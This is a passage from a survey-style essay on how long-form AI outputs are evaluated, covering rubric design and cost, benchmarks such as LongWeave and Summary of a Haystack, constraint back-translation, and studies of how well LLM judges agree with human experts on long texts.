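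Overly specific criteria can also penalize an answer for being better than the rubric's writer expected. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes rubrics that require a particular software library when others would work, assume a legal jurisdiction that the user never mentioned, or deduct points for reasonable caveats.

A second survey called *SoK*, on grading legal answers, recommends that the rubric include separate paths for acceptable alternative answers. This helps only when experts can list the alternatives in advance, so the rubric can still miss insights that nobody anticipated, which may be the most valuable part of a research report.

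*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that when a task has no single correct answer, the rubric writer has nothing to base the criteria on. That seems too strong, because a check such as "at least two of the following" accepts many answers. But the survey also cites JudgmentBench, which found that comparing two answers directly worked substantially better than rubric scoring on expert legal tasks. For some kinds of writing, experts may recognize the better answer more easily than they can list what makes it better.

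Experts can't list every possible mistake, so *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports, combines 101 rubric items with a separate check of each report's claims, including uncited ones. The claim check covers false statements that no negative criterion describes.

### Criteria that depend on each other

The formula adds up the criteria as if each mattered independently. Sharma and colleagues give weights of 4 or 5 to criteria that a response must meet to be adequate, but a response can fail one of these and still score high. If a rubric has one essential criterion worth 5 points and fifteen optional ones worth 3 each, a response that fails only the essential one scores 45/50, or 90%. Sharma and colleagues warn that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound answer that lacks polish. Publishing the results for essential criteria separately would distinguish these cases.

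Some criteria are alternatives to each other. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how AI tutors respond to students with challenging behavior, and each criterion describes a different strategy that has worked for similar students. The benchmark counts a response as successful if it meets any one criterion, because a tutor who tried all the strategies at once would probably do badly, and requiring several could favor vague answers that mention everything.

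Some criteria overlap. If a report gets a company's revenue wrong, it may also get the profit margin and the recommendation wrong, and lose points three times for one mistake. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) advises rubric writers to avoid overlapping criteria for this reason. But a rubric that checks only the revenue doesn't measure whether the rest of the analysis was sound. The legal survey suggests judging later steps against the writer's own earlier decision, so a candidate who makes one error but reasons well from it still gets credit for the reasoning. Law examiners can do this fairly easily, but a judge that grades each criterion in isolation would need to be given the earlier decision.

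### The cost of expert time

*ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt. At that rate, a benchmark with 5,000 prompts would take 140,000 hours. Evaluators also need new prompts from time to time, because the right answers change and models may see published rubrics during training.

Reusing a rubric across cases reduces the expert time needed per case. The rubric for legal summaries in *ExpertLongBench* took more than 10 hours of expert effort and serves 100 cases. But every case also needs a reference summary, and Ruan and colleagues estimate that a skilled lawyer needs over 10 hours to write one for a complex case. Criteria can also be drawn from what experts have already published. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which takes its criteria from survey articles and covers about 21,400 questions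 in 75 fields, with roughly 7.5 criteria per question.

Models can write criteria much more cheaply, but the results are mixed. Dhole and Agichtein found that criteria from a model that saw only the question matched human-written ones poorly. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions helped, but someone has to write those rubrics first. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their human-written criteria, agreement between judges and people fell by roughly 20 points on yes-or-no grading. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement slightly.

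The model used to build a benchmark can also affect which system ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 built *DRBench Pro*, and Claude Opus 5 came first. Huang and colleagues rebuilt part of the benchmark with another company's model, Kimi K2.6, and retested four systems on ten requests. Claude still had the highest average, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten requests are too few to show how much of the original lead came from the choice of builder. GAMUT may have a similar bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted its rubrics, people revised them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then finished first. Testing for this would require another model to draft the rubrics, because changing the judge leaves the rubrics the same.

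## Building the task backwards from the answer

Rubrics take a lot of expert work, largely because experts start with a request and then have to work out what a good response would contain. LongWeave reverses the order. A script first sets what the response must contain, then generates materials and a request to match. Xiao and colleagues argue that extracting checks from existing material is error-prone, because broad checks are too vague to apply and writing very detailed ones means trying to cover every corner case. If the checks come first, the evaluator knows exactly what to look for, and the request can still be for something people want, such as a sales report or a news article.

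### How LongWeave builds a task

The script begins with a set of attributes $\theta$, such as how many sales to include in the table and how many questions to ask about them. It draws these at random from the permitted settings $\Theta$ and uses them to generate three things together:

$$(X_{\text{raw}},\ C,\ V) \leftarrow f_{\text{gen}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \sim \Theta$$

Here $f_{\text{gen}}$ is the script, $X_{\text{raw}}$ is the material, $C$ is the list of constraints and $V$ is the list of verifiers. A constraint is a requirement given to the model, and its verifier is the item that the output must contain or satisfy. In the sales task, each constraint is a question about the table and its verifier is the correct answer.

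The model $\mathcal{L}$ then receives the material, some general instructions $I_{\text{task}}$ and the constraints. It writes an output $O$, which a scoring function compares with the verifiers:

$$O = \mathcal{L}(X_{\text{raw}},\ I_{\text{task}},\ C), \qquad S = \text{Score}(O,\ V)$$

The preprint calls this method Constraint-Verifier Evaluation. The version that Xiao and colleagues published at EMNLP in November 2025 calls it Target-Anchored Evaluation and uses the word "anchors" for constraints. The two abstracts otherwise describe the same procedure.

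For the sales task, the script works as follows.

1. It chooses a region, a month, a sales target and the previous period's sales, and takes salespeople, products and cities from prepared lists.
2. It decides at random what will stand out in the data. The team might miss its target, for example, or one salesperson might do unusually well.
3. It generates the individual sales, with these decisions influencing who sells what, to whom and for how much.
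4. It calculates totals, averages and rankings from the finished table and writes them up as short conclusions, such as the average deal size across 200 transactions.
5. It pairs each conclusion with a question. The model gets the questions, and the evaluator keeps the conclusions.

The script fixes the trends first and calculates the exact answers once the table exists, so it doesn't literally start with the answers. But the answers are ready before any model writes a report, and they come from arithmetic rather than from a person's reading of the table.

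### The seven tasks

LongWeave has seven tasks. The last column below gives the highest score that any model achieved, averaged over all output lengths.

| Task | What the model must do | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixing | Repair a Python program full of style violations | Whether the program runs, its style and its length | 70.1 |
| Biography | Turn a list of facts about an invented person into prose | Share of the facts included | 89.3 |
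| Sales report | Write a report that answers questions about a table | Share of questions answered, and whether the answers are correct | 35.7 |
| News writing | Write an article that includes given statements, with their style corrected | Share of statements included, and their style | 31.8 |
| Dictionary generation | Write a list of random keys and values, with one given pair at a given position | Whether the pair is present, its position and the length of the list | 60.1 |
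| State machine | Apply a table of rules to a string of digits and record every step | Share of correct steps | 33.1 |
| Paragraph reordering | Restore the order of a document's shuffled paragraphs | Kendall's tau | 91.5 |

The first four tasks use a judge for at least part of the score. In the other three, a program does all the scoring.

Scripts produce only some of the materials. The paragraphs in the reordering task come from real web pages, and GPT-4o wrote the news topics and statements. The model receives a version of each statement that breaks a rule of the Associated Press stylebook (the constraint) and must include the correct version (the verifier) in its output. For example, a model given "I have 7 apples" must include "I have seven apples", so it can't just copy the statement.

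### Scoring a biography with three facts

The biography script invents a person and builds a network of jobs, works, events and acquaintances around them. It then takes the parts of the network closest to that person and writes each link as a fact with a subject, a relationship and an object. Three facts from LongWeave's sample prompt, slightly reworded, are:

| Subject | Relationship | Object |
|---|---|---|
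| Manifesto on "E-Markets" | was written by | Ambassador Cathy Allen |
| Manifesto on "E-Markets" | came out in | 1874 |
| Ambassador Cathy Allen | took part in | a "Major Promotion" in 1821 |

These are the constraints. The script also turns each one into an ordinary sentence, which is the verifier. The judge reads the finished biography and marks each sentence true if the biography contains that fact in any wording, and false otherwise.

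Suppose the biography says that Allen published the manifesto in 1874 but leaves out the promotion. It contains two of the three facts, so it scores 67%. Adding an invented childhood in Vienna would not change the score. Xiao and colleagues mention penalties for fabricated information in this task, but their instructions tell the judge to check only whether each required fact is present.

The biography task has only this one measure. Where a task has several, its score is their harmonic mean. For $n$ sub-scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, that is

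$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

With two sub-scores, this is the same calculation that combines precision and recall in an F1 score. If a sales report gets 0.9 for answering the questions and 0.3 for answering them correctly, the ordinary average is 0.60, but the harmonic mean is

$$H = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.3}} = 0.45$$

The overall score depends mostly on the lower sub-score, so a model can't make up for wrong answers by attempting every question. This suits the sales report, since a complete report that is mostly wrong isn't useful. A score of 35.7 therefore doesn't mean the model got 35.7% of the questions right.

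### Results

Xiao and colleagues tested 23 models with target lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. There were 200 samples for each task at each length, or 5,600 per model. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 54.56, and its score fell from 63.86 at 1,000 tokens to 42.28 at 8,000. The last column below gives each model's average output length at the 8,000-token setting.

| Model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Average | Length written at 8,000 |
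|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 54.6 | 1,558 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.8 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 42.1 | 50.9 | 1,780 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 | 50.4 | 2,385 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 | 48.0 | 2,948 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 | 42.3 | 948 |

The paper gives these lengths in words in one place and tokens in another, but in either unit the outputs were much shorter than requested. Qwen3-14B wrote the most, and it averaged only about 3,750. The scores at 8,000 therefore reflect how models handle a request for a very long text much more than the quality of very long texts.

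The fall at 8,000 may come from the longer input as well as the longer output, because the script adds more sales records, facts and questions as the target length grows.

The team examined 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on. GPT-5 labelled the failures and people checked the labels. In 30% of the 1,233 failures, the model did the easy parts of a request and ignored the harder constraints. In another 17%, it never stopped reasoning and ran out of room for the answer. Drifting away from the instructions as the text went on, leaving out facts, and writing the wrong length each made up 12% to 14%, and calculation errors made up 10%. Only 2% were invented facts and 1% were repetition. Another model would probably have a different mix, and one that doesn't reason first couldn't run out of room by reasoning too long.

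These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Nobody seems to have published LongWeave scores for newer models.

### How realistic the tasks are

Xiao and colleagues describe the tasks as grounded in real-world scenarios, but they report no test of this. They checked how much the scores depend on the number of samples and the choice of judge. They didn't ask users whether they would send such requests, or compare the requests with real ones. Readers can form their own opinion from the sample prompts in the appendix.

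Two of the tasks hardly resemble anything people ask for. The sample state-machine prompt gives a table of nine rules, such as "in state S0, an input of 2 leads to state S2", and a long string of digits. The model has to write out every step and isn't allowed to write code. The dictionary prompt asks for 20 entries made of random 32-character strings, with a specified entry at index 12. Both tasks would suit LongProc.

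Paragraph reordering uses real text, but writers rarely need to put shuffled paragraphs back in order. The sample, a Wikipedia article on implied powers, also contains clues unrelated to the argument. One segment begins with the site's navigation links and another ends with its trademark notice, so a model could place both correctly without understanding the article.

The biography task resembles real work in form, but its facts don't fit together. Cathy Allen took part in a promotion in 1821 and published a book about "E-Markets" in 1874, and her biography must also cover two people born in 1961 and 1979. The appendix describes how the script keeps dates consistent with people's lifespans, but the method evidently doesn't always work. A biographer normally has to decide which facts matter and what connects them, but here the model has to include every fact, and the facts have no sensible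 connection.

The sample news prompt asks for an article about glowing, genetically modified forests in an invented country called Aurora. It lists 20 statements, many of which repeat each other, that the article must contain in corrected form. Journalists do have to follow a stylebook, but an editor would be more likely to ask them to correct a draft than to assemble an article from 20 faulty sentences.

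Code fixing and the sales report are the most convincing tasks. Programmers clean up code to meet a style guide, although formatting tools already handle a lot of that work. A manager could plausibly hand over a sales table with a list of questions.

The mix of tasks affects the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-4o by 12 points overall, but almost all of that lead comes from code, dictionaries, state machines and paragraph order. On the three tasks that ask for prose, DeepSeek-R1 averages 47.1 and GPT-4o 46.3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash comes first with 48.9. Someone choosing a model to write reports should look at the scores for those tasks and ignore the total.

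### How verifiable the scores are

For the three tasks that a program scores, LongWeave is as verifiable as LongProc. The other four rely on a judge, normally Qwen2.5-72B. To test how much the choice of judge matters, Xiao and colleagues had six judges score the same outputs from one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Code fixing | Biography | Sales report | News writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
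| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 60.1 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.8 | 60.7 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 30.6 |
| o3-mini | 45.2 | 59.9 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8 | 57.9 | 21.7 | 10.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 | 58.0 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 23.3 |

Changing the judge can move one model's news-writing score about as far as the gap between the best and worst models. The score ranges from 10.4 with o3-mini as the judge to 28.9 with GPT-4o, while news-writing scores across all the models in the main results ran from 11.8 to 31.8. The total scores vary less, and the paper presents the fact that those from the four strongest judges are within two points of each other as evidence of stability.

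The total hides this partly because it averages seven tasks, so an 18.5-point swing in one task moves it by only 2.6 points. Differences between judges also partly cancel across tasks. GPT-4o was the most generous of the strong judges on news but the strictest on code and sales reports.

By contrast, the biography scores barely depend on the judge. This fits the idea that a judge is reliable when its question is narrow enough. There is little room for opinion about whether a biography mentions that a book came out in 1874. In the news task, the judge must also decide whether a statement follows the style rules. Some of these, such as using simple language and avoiding "long or complex sentences", require an opinion to apply even though they are written in the stylebook.

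Scoring can go wrong even when the judge is given a narrow question, as in the code task. The judge only decides whether the output is a complete program that responds to the original, while other tools check whether it runs and follows the style rules. But with the two smaller judges, the score fell from over 40 to under 4, presumably because they rejected most of the programs.

The team didn't compare the judges' verdicts with people's, so readers can't tell whether 10.4 or 28.9 is more accurate. They also changed the judge for only one model, so the results don't show whether another judge would rank the models differently. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest news-writing score when it was also the judge, but its lead was only 1.2 points, so this may be a coincidence.

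### Planting findings in documents

Answers can be calculated from a sales table, but most reports draw on documents. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had already done something similar for documents by generating them with known findings planted in the text.

"Summary of a Haystack" starts with a topic, such as three students discussing how to prepare for an exam. A language model divides the topic into subtopics and writes several specific findings, called insights, for each one. For every document, a script picks a random set of insights, and a language model writes about 750 words that must include them all. The result is a "haystack" of about 100 documents and 93,000 tokens, in which every insight appears at least five times and the evaluator knows where. The benchmark has ten haystacks and 92 requests.

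A typical request asks what the students say about managing stress. The model answers in bullet points and cites the documents that support each one. A judge decides whether the answer covers each planted insight fully (100), partly (50) or not at all (0). A program then compares the citations with the true list of documents and calculates an F1 score. The joint score multiplies the two for each insight and averages the results. The paper gives this example:

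| Planted insight | Coverage | Citation F1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study | 100 | 29% | 29.0 |
| Use the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning | 50 | 73% | 36.5 |
| Do ten minutes of deep breathing before bed | 0 | none | 0.0 |

The joint score is the average of the last column, 21.8. The first insight appears in documents 8, 32, 79, 83 and 95, but the answer cites 79 and 80. Only 79 is correct, so precision is 0.5 (one of two citations) and recall is 0.2 (one of five documents), which gives an F1 of 0.29.

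The request doesn't reveal the insights, so the model has to find them. Because researchers know where the insights are, they can also run experiments that would be difficult with real documents. When Laban and colleagues moved the relevant documents to the end of the input, GPT-4o's joint score rose from 11.4 to 24.1. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when those documents were at the beginning.

The judge is also better validated than LongWeave's. GPT-4o's coverage scores correlated at 0.72 with human annotators' scores, while pairs of annotators correlated at 0.77 with each other. Judging 200 answers cost about $7 with GPT-4o and $325 with people.

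To estimate human performance, two annotators wrote ten summaries in two-hour sessions. They saw only the relevant documents and averaged a joint score of 56.1 for coverage and citation. The best system in the same conditions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 44.6. Claude 3 Opus covered more of the insights than people did (81.4 against 74.5) but was much worse at citing them (50.7 against 73.9). Even in 2024, a reader who only wanted the main points might have been better off with the model's summary.

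This benchmark comes closer than LongWeave to what a research tool does, but simplifies it in several ways. The answers are only 200 to 300 words long, and the request specifies the number of bullet points. The documents never refer to one another, because the language model wrote each one separately. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this probably leaves artificial signals that make the task easier. A good report also has to deal with real sources that disagree, repeat each other's mistakes and vary in quality. In these haystacks every planted insight is equally worth reporting, so the test can't measure whether a model can pick out the findings that matter.

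### Requests with no answer behind them

The method works only when an answer exists at the start. In *BENCHAGENTS*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) built two benchmarks with the same system, but only one starts with an answer. Separate copies of GPT-4o plan the tasks, generate them, check them and score the results, while people edit the plans and code.

The first benchmark is about scheduling meetings. The generator picks a time and then creates each person's availability around it, so there should be at least one solution. A program accepts any time that satisfies all the constraints, as in LongProc's travel-planning task. For example, if one person is free on Monday from 9:30 to 12:30 and the other from 8:15 to 12:30, a one-hour meeting with five minutes free on either side could start any time from 9:35 to 11:25.

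The second benchmark requires longer texts, such as lesson plans, recipes and technical reports. GPT-4o chooses a topic and adds constraints one after another. One sample prompt is for an article about underfitting in machine learning that never discusses overfitting and that explains the limits of linear models if it mentions linear regression. Nobody has written a text that meets all of these constraints, so it may be impossible to meet them all.

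Only 73% of these requests passed an automatic feasibility check, compared with 93% of the scheduling problems. The requests that failed often had contradictory constraints on where something should go. Butt and colleagues discarded them, but the check agreed with human annotators only 76% of the time, so there are probably still some impossible requests that a model can't be faulted for failing.

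Scoring also had to rely on a judge again. In a test on 20 requests, the judge's accuracy ranged from 70% for constraints that apply to every item in a list to 100% for keeping to the topic. The benchmark is open-ended, like real writing requests, but it has lost most of the certainty that comes from starting with an answer.

### Copying the constraints into the text

Another way to guarantee that an answer exists is to start with a real article. A language model reads the article and lists constraints that the article satisfies, and the model under test has to write a new article that satisfies them too. Researchers call this back-translation. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) show in *UNSPECIFIC* that the constraints often contain details copied from the original article, so a model can satisfy them by copying those details into its own.

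One source article is about students walking out of school in Alaska. A constraint drawn from it requires the model to identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organizer, so the model only has to repeat the name. Few users would include such a detail, since they usually don't know exactly what an unwritten article will contain.

The first of the study's three proposed changes is to draw constraints from two similar articles, using only what the articles have in common. The constraint about Alaska then becomes a request to describe how the protests were organized, including the role of student government or community groups, and the model has to choose which groups to write about.

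However, general constraints can be too easy to satisfy, such as "Include detailed accounts of the middle portion of events." The second change is therefore to have a model write an article without seeing the constraints, then make any constraint that the article happens to satisfy harder. Between 53% and 61% of the constraints from two articles needed this, compared with 19% to 30% of those from one article. This check is useful for any benchmark, because a constraint that models satisfy without seeing it measures very little.

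With both changes, the share of constraints that GPT-5 Mini satisfied in news articles fell from 90% to 78%. Two annotators also found the new constraints more natural. They preferred lists written by crowdworkers to the old method's lists by 59% to 36%, but slightly preferred the new method's lists to the crowdworkers', by 48% to 41%. LongWeave lacks this kind of realism test. However, the annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.31), and every list had 39 constraints. The paper notes that few users are willing to type out that many.

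The third change is to the scoring. A language model shortens each article to a quarter of its length, and the judge checks the constraints again on the summary. If the article satisfied a constraint only in a passing phrase, the summary will probably leave that phrase out. Across nine models, the summaries still satisfied only 28% of the constraints that the news articles had satisfied, compared with 63% for blog posts.

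The models' ranking can also change. On news articles with the new constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied more of the constraints than GPT-5 Mini in the full text (85% against 79%) but fewer in the summary (23% against 36%).

It would be wrong to conclude that models satisfied the other 72% of the news constraints superficially. The articles are about 500 words long, so the summaries have only about 125 words in which to satisfy 39 constraints. To separate the two effects, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues asked models to write a 125-word article directly. These are the results with constraints from a single article:

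| Model and type of text | Full article | Summary | Short article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, news | 78.8% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, blogs | 83.2% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, news | 31.2% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, blogs | 32.2% | 18.4% | 19.9% |

For GPT-5 Mini, lack of space seems to explain most of the fall, since its short articles did little better than its summaries. The evidence of superficial writing is stronger for Llama 3 8B on news, where the short articles satisfied three times as many constraints as the summaries. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the model tries to satisfy the constraints only when writing the short article. Some constraints also concern details that a reader would want covered in only one sentence of a news story, such as the name of a protest's organizer.

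The loophole matters for LongWeave because some of its tasks also give the model the content it must include. In the biography task, a model could score 100% by copying out the list of facts as sentences, and models score far higher on this task than on any other prose task. The facts are at least too arbitrary for a model to include by luck.

The news task discourages copying by putting errors in the statements, but models may copy the statements anyway. LongWeave's sample article repeats several almost word for word, including one that wrongly joins two sentences with a comma. It also describes Aurora as "a fictional nation known for its commitment to environmental innovation", taking the word "fictional" from the prompt. Copying is much less of a risk in the sales task, because the prompt contains only the questions and a table in which the model has to find the answers.

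## How well judges agree with experts on long texts

A benchmark relies on a judge's verdicts unless a program does all the scoring. The case for using real requests is much stronger if the judge's verdicts match those of experts.

There was little evidence for long texts until recently, because the standard tests of judges use texts that average about 100 to 450 tokens. Chen and colleagues released LongJudgeBench in June 2026 to fill this gap. Its texts average 9,250 tokens and come from six datasets with human verdicts.

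| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Average tokens | Source of the human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | Three experts per report |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports, with their tables and figures | 10,131 | Two annotators per report |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 28,758 | Two doctoral researchers per topic |
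| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 3,509 | Trained evaluators |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers to questions | 3,053 | At least two annotators per answer |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical systematic reviews | 4,764 | Eight graduate students per pair |

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, one both with and without reasoning before its verdict. They tested each judge in four settings: with only the request and the text, with a rubric added, with a reference added, and with both added. On most of the datasets, accuracy is the share of text pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as the human raters. On VerifyBench, it is the share of answers that the judge correctly labels as right or wrong.

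The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, averaged 67.4%. Only 12 of the 32 combinations exceeded 60%, and the mean was 56.4%. A more capable model wasn't always a better judge. GPT-5.2 averaged 45% to 53%, depending on the setting, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, averaged 55% to 61%. The study included no Claude or Gemini models, and stronger models have appeared since.

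### Why 50% is not exactly chance

Chen and colleagues describe the mean as only slightly above a random baseline of 50%, but that baseline assumes the judge always has to pick a winner. On the research reports, the judge scores each text separately and a program compares the scores. Equal scores amount to a tie, which counts as wrong unless the experts also tied.

Suppose a judge knows nothing about quality, ties on a share $t$ of the pairs and guesses on the others, while the experts tie on a share $u$. Its expected accuracy is

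$$p = tu + \frac{(1-t)(1-u)}{2}$$

If the judge calls a tie on 40% of pairs and the experts on 5%, the baseline is about 31%. Chen and colleagues also count failures as wrong, which lowers the baseline further. The judge fails, for example, when the texts don't fit into its input or when it refuses to assess a question about criminal law.

With no rubric or reference, GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of only 35% on RealDeepResearch, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the experts', so it did better than chance. When it used a rubric to judge the structure of surveys, its accuracy was 28% and its rank correlation was almost exactly zero, so 28% was apparently about what it would have achieved on that task by guessing.

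An accuracy below 50% may mean that a judge can't tell the texts apart, rather than that it prefers the worse one. That is still a serious weakness in a benchmark that ranks systems. The eight judges averaged 58% on creative writing, where 50% is a fair baseline because the judge picks one of two texts and the dataset excludes ties.

### What references and rubrics add

The average accuracy of the eight judges on each task, calculated from the published results, was as follows:

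| Task | Request and text only | With rubric | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| RealDeepResearch | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Surveys: structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Surveys: content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

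References helped most on average, but nearly all of the benefit came from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge only has to compare it with the answer in the text. On the research reports, surveys and medical reviews, references raised average accuracy from 52% to 54%, and rubrics raised it to 55%. VerifyBench therefore considerably raises the headline figure of 67.4%, though it involves little judgement of quality. That figure also excludes creative writing, which has no suitable references.

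Rubrics were very useful for DeepResearch Bench, where experts scored reports on stated dimensions such as comprehensiveness and insight. But rubrics made judges worse at assessing the content of surveys and the insight of medical reviews. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, a rubric raised accuracy on survey structure from 42% to 72% but lowered accuracy on survey content from 33% to 20%.

### Length, order and padding

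Longer texts were harder to judge in some datasets but not in others. Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, it was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative texts, and there was no clear pattern on the medical reviews.

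The order of the texts can matter more. A judge has position bias if it tends to favor whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. To measure this, Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the same position both times, and so preferred a different text each time. On creative writing, this happened with 10.6% of pairs for Kimi K2.6 and 78.7% for GPT-4o mini. On medical reviews, the rates ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%.

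A reversed pair counts as half right, because the judge picks the better text in one order and the worse text in the other. If a judge always picked a winner, reversed its preference on a share $r$ of the pairs, and had an overall accuracy of $A$, its estimated accuracy on the other pairs is $(A - r/2)/(1 - r)$.

| Judge, on creative writing | Pairs reversed | Overall accuracy | Estimated accuracy on the other pairs |
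|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent judge here but not the most accurate. It rarely changed its choice when the order of the texts was swapped, but people often disagreed with that choice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its choice on most pairs, but its stable choices were right fairly often, perhaps because those pairs were easier. Showing each pair in both orders therefore removes one source of error, but a judge that chooses consistently may still choose the worse text.

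Judges can also reward padding. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the general use of simulation software at length, but it had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. Another response, of about 14,000 tokens, described the wrong streaming technology. The same judge gave it 8.85, and people gave it 5.37.

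A judge that gave every response three points too many would still rank them correctly, so gaps of over three points don't by themselves show that a judge ranks responses badly. Chen and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the examples show a plausible way for a judge to go wrong but not how often it happens.

### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether judges recognize creativity, style and emotional effect when neither text has obvious errors. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts, two thirds in English and one third in Chinese. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the original texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained evaluators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The team kept a pair only if at least two of its three evaluators preferred the same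 text and the scores were at least a point apart.

The 14 general-purpose judges agreed with the evaluators on an average of 53.9% of pairs. Doubao 1.5 Pro, from ByteDance, did best, with 68.7% in English and 62.5% in Chinese. OpenAI's o3 reached only 48.1% and 42.0%, so its ability to reason through problems didn't make it a good judge of stories.

Despite these low scores, the human preferences follow some pattern that at least one model could detect. The study also tested reward models, which score texts to help train other models. One small reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, agreed with the evaluators on 81.8% of English pairs and 73.3% of Chinese ones. The paper's abstract presents 81.8% as the result for this kind of model, but the other two models of this kind reached only 57% and 63% in English. The pattern in the preferences may be partly about length.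 The study describes the pairs as matched for length, but in English the length of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as that of the rejected ones.

Agreement also varied greatly by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 80% of English poems but only 35% of scripts. The reported percentages imply only about 25 pairs in each of those genres, so chance could explain much of the gap. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, which suggests that they shared a preference the evaluators didn't have. Averaging their votes would not have corrected it.

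### When judges supply the right answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports better results, but its labels are weaker evidence. The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning, with responses that average about 3,000 tokens. In the first four categories, a judge has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A small reward model had the highest overall score, 74.9%, and GPT-4.1 scored 74.6%.

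For those four categories, models rather than people chose the best response. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each request and scored the responses. The procedure then picked one response and three lower-scoring ones, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the first was clearly better than each of the others. Chen and colleagues object that this is circular, because a judge can score well by sharing the preferences of GPT-4o and Gemini.

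The objection is right, but the evaluation is less circular than it sounds. When GPT-4o picked the best response directly, it chose the labelled one in only 57% of the writing tasks and 47% of the question-answering tasks, even though the labels were based on its own scores. The same model can evidently reach different conclusions when it scores against criteria and when it chooses directly. The benchmark can't show which method is closer to what people think.

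Two parts of the study avoid the problem. In mathematical reasoning, a rule determines whether each answer is correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct answer in 90% of pairs. Huang, He and colleagues also planted a factual or safety error at various points in responses of different lengths, so they knew which response was worse. How well general-purpose models detected the error depended on its position and the response's length. Reward models that output only a number were less affected by changes in length.

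### Judging one criterion at a time

If overall judgements are unreliable, evaluators can ask judges narrower questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 items. In each item, the judge reads a long output and decides whether it meets one criterion. About two thirds of the items concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern records of a model's work on a coding task, which average 49,400 tokens and include every command and error.

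The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every criterion as met therefore scores 50%.

| Material | Best judge | Its balanced accuracy | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding records | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

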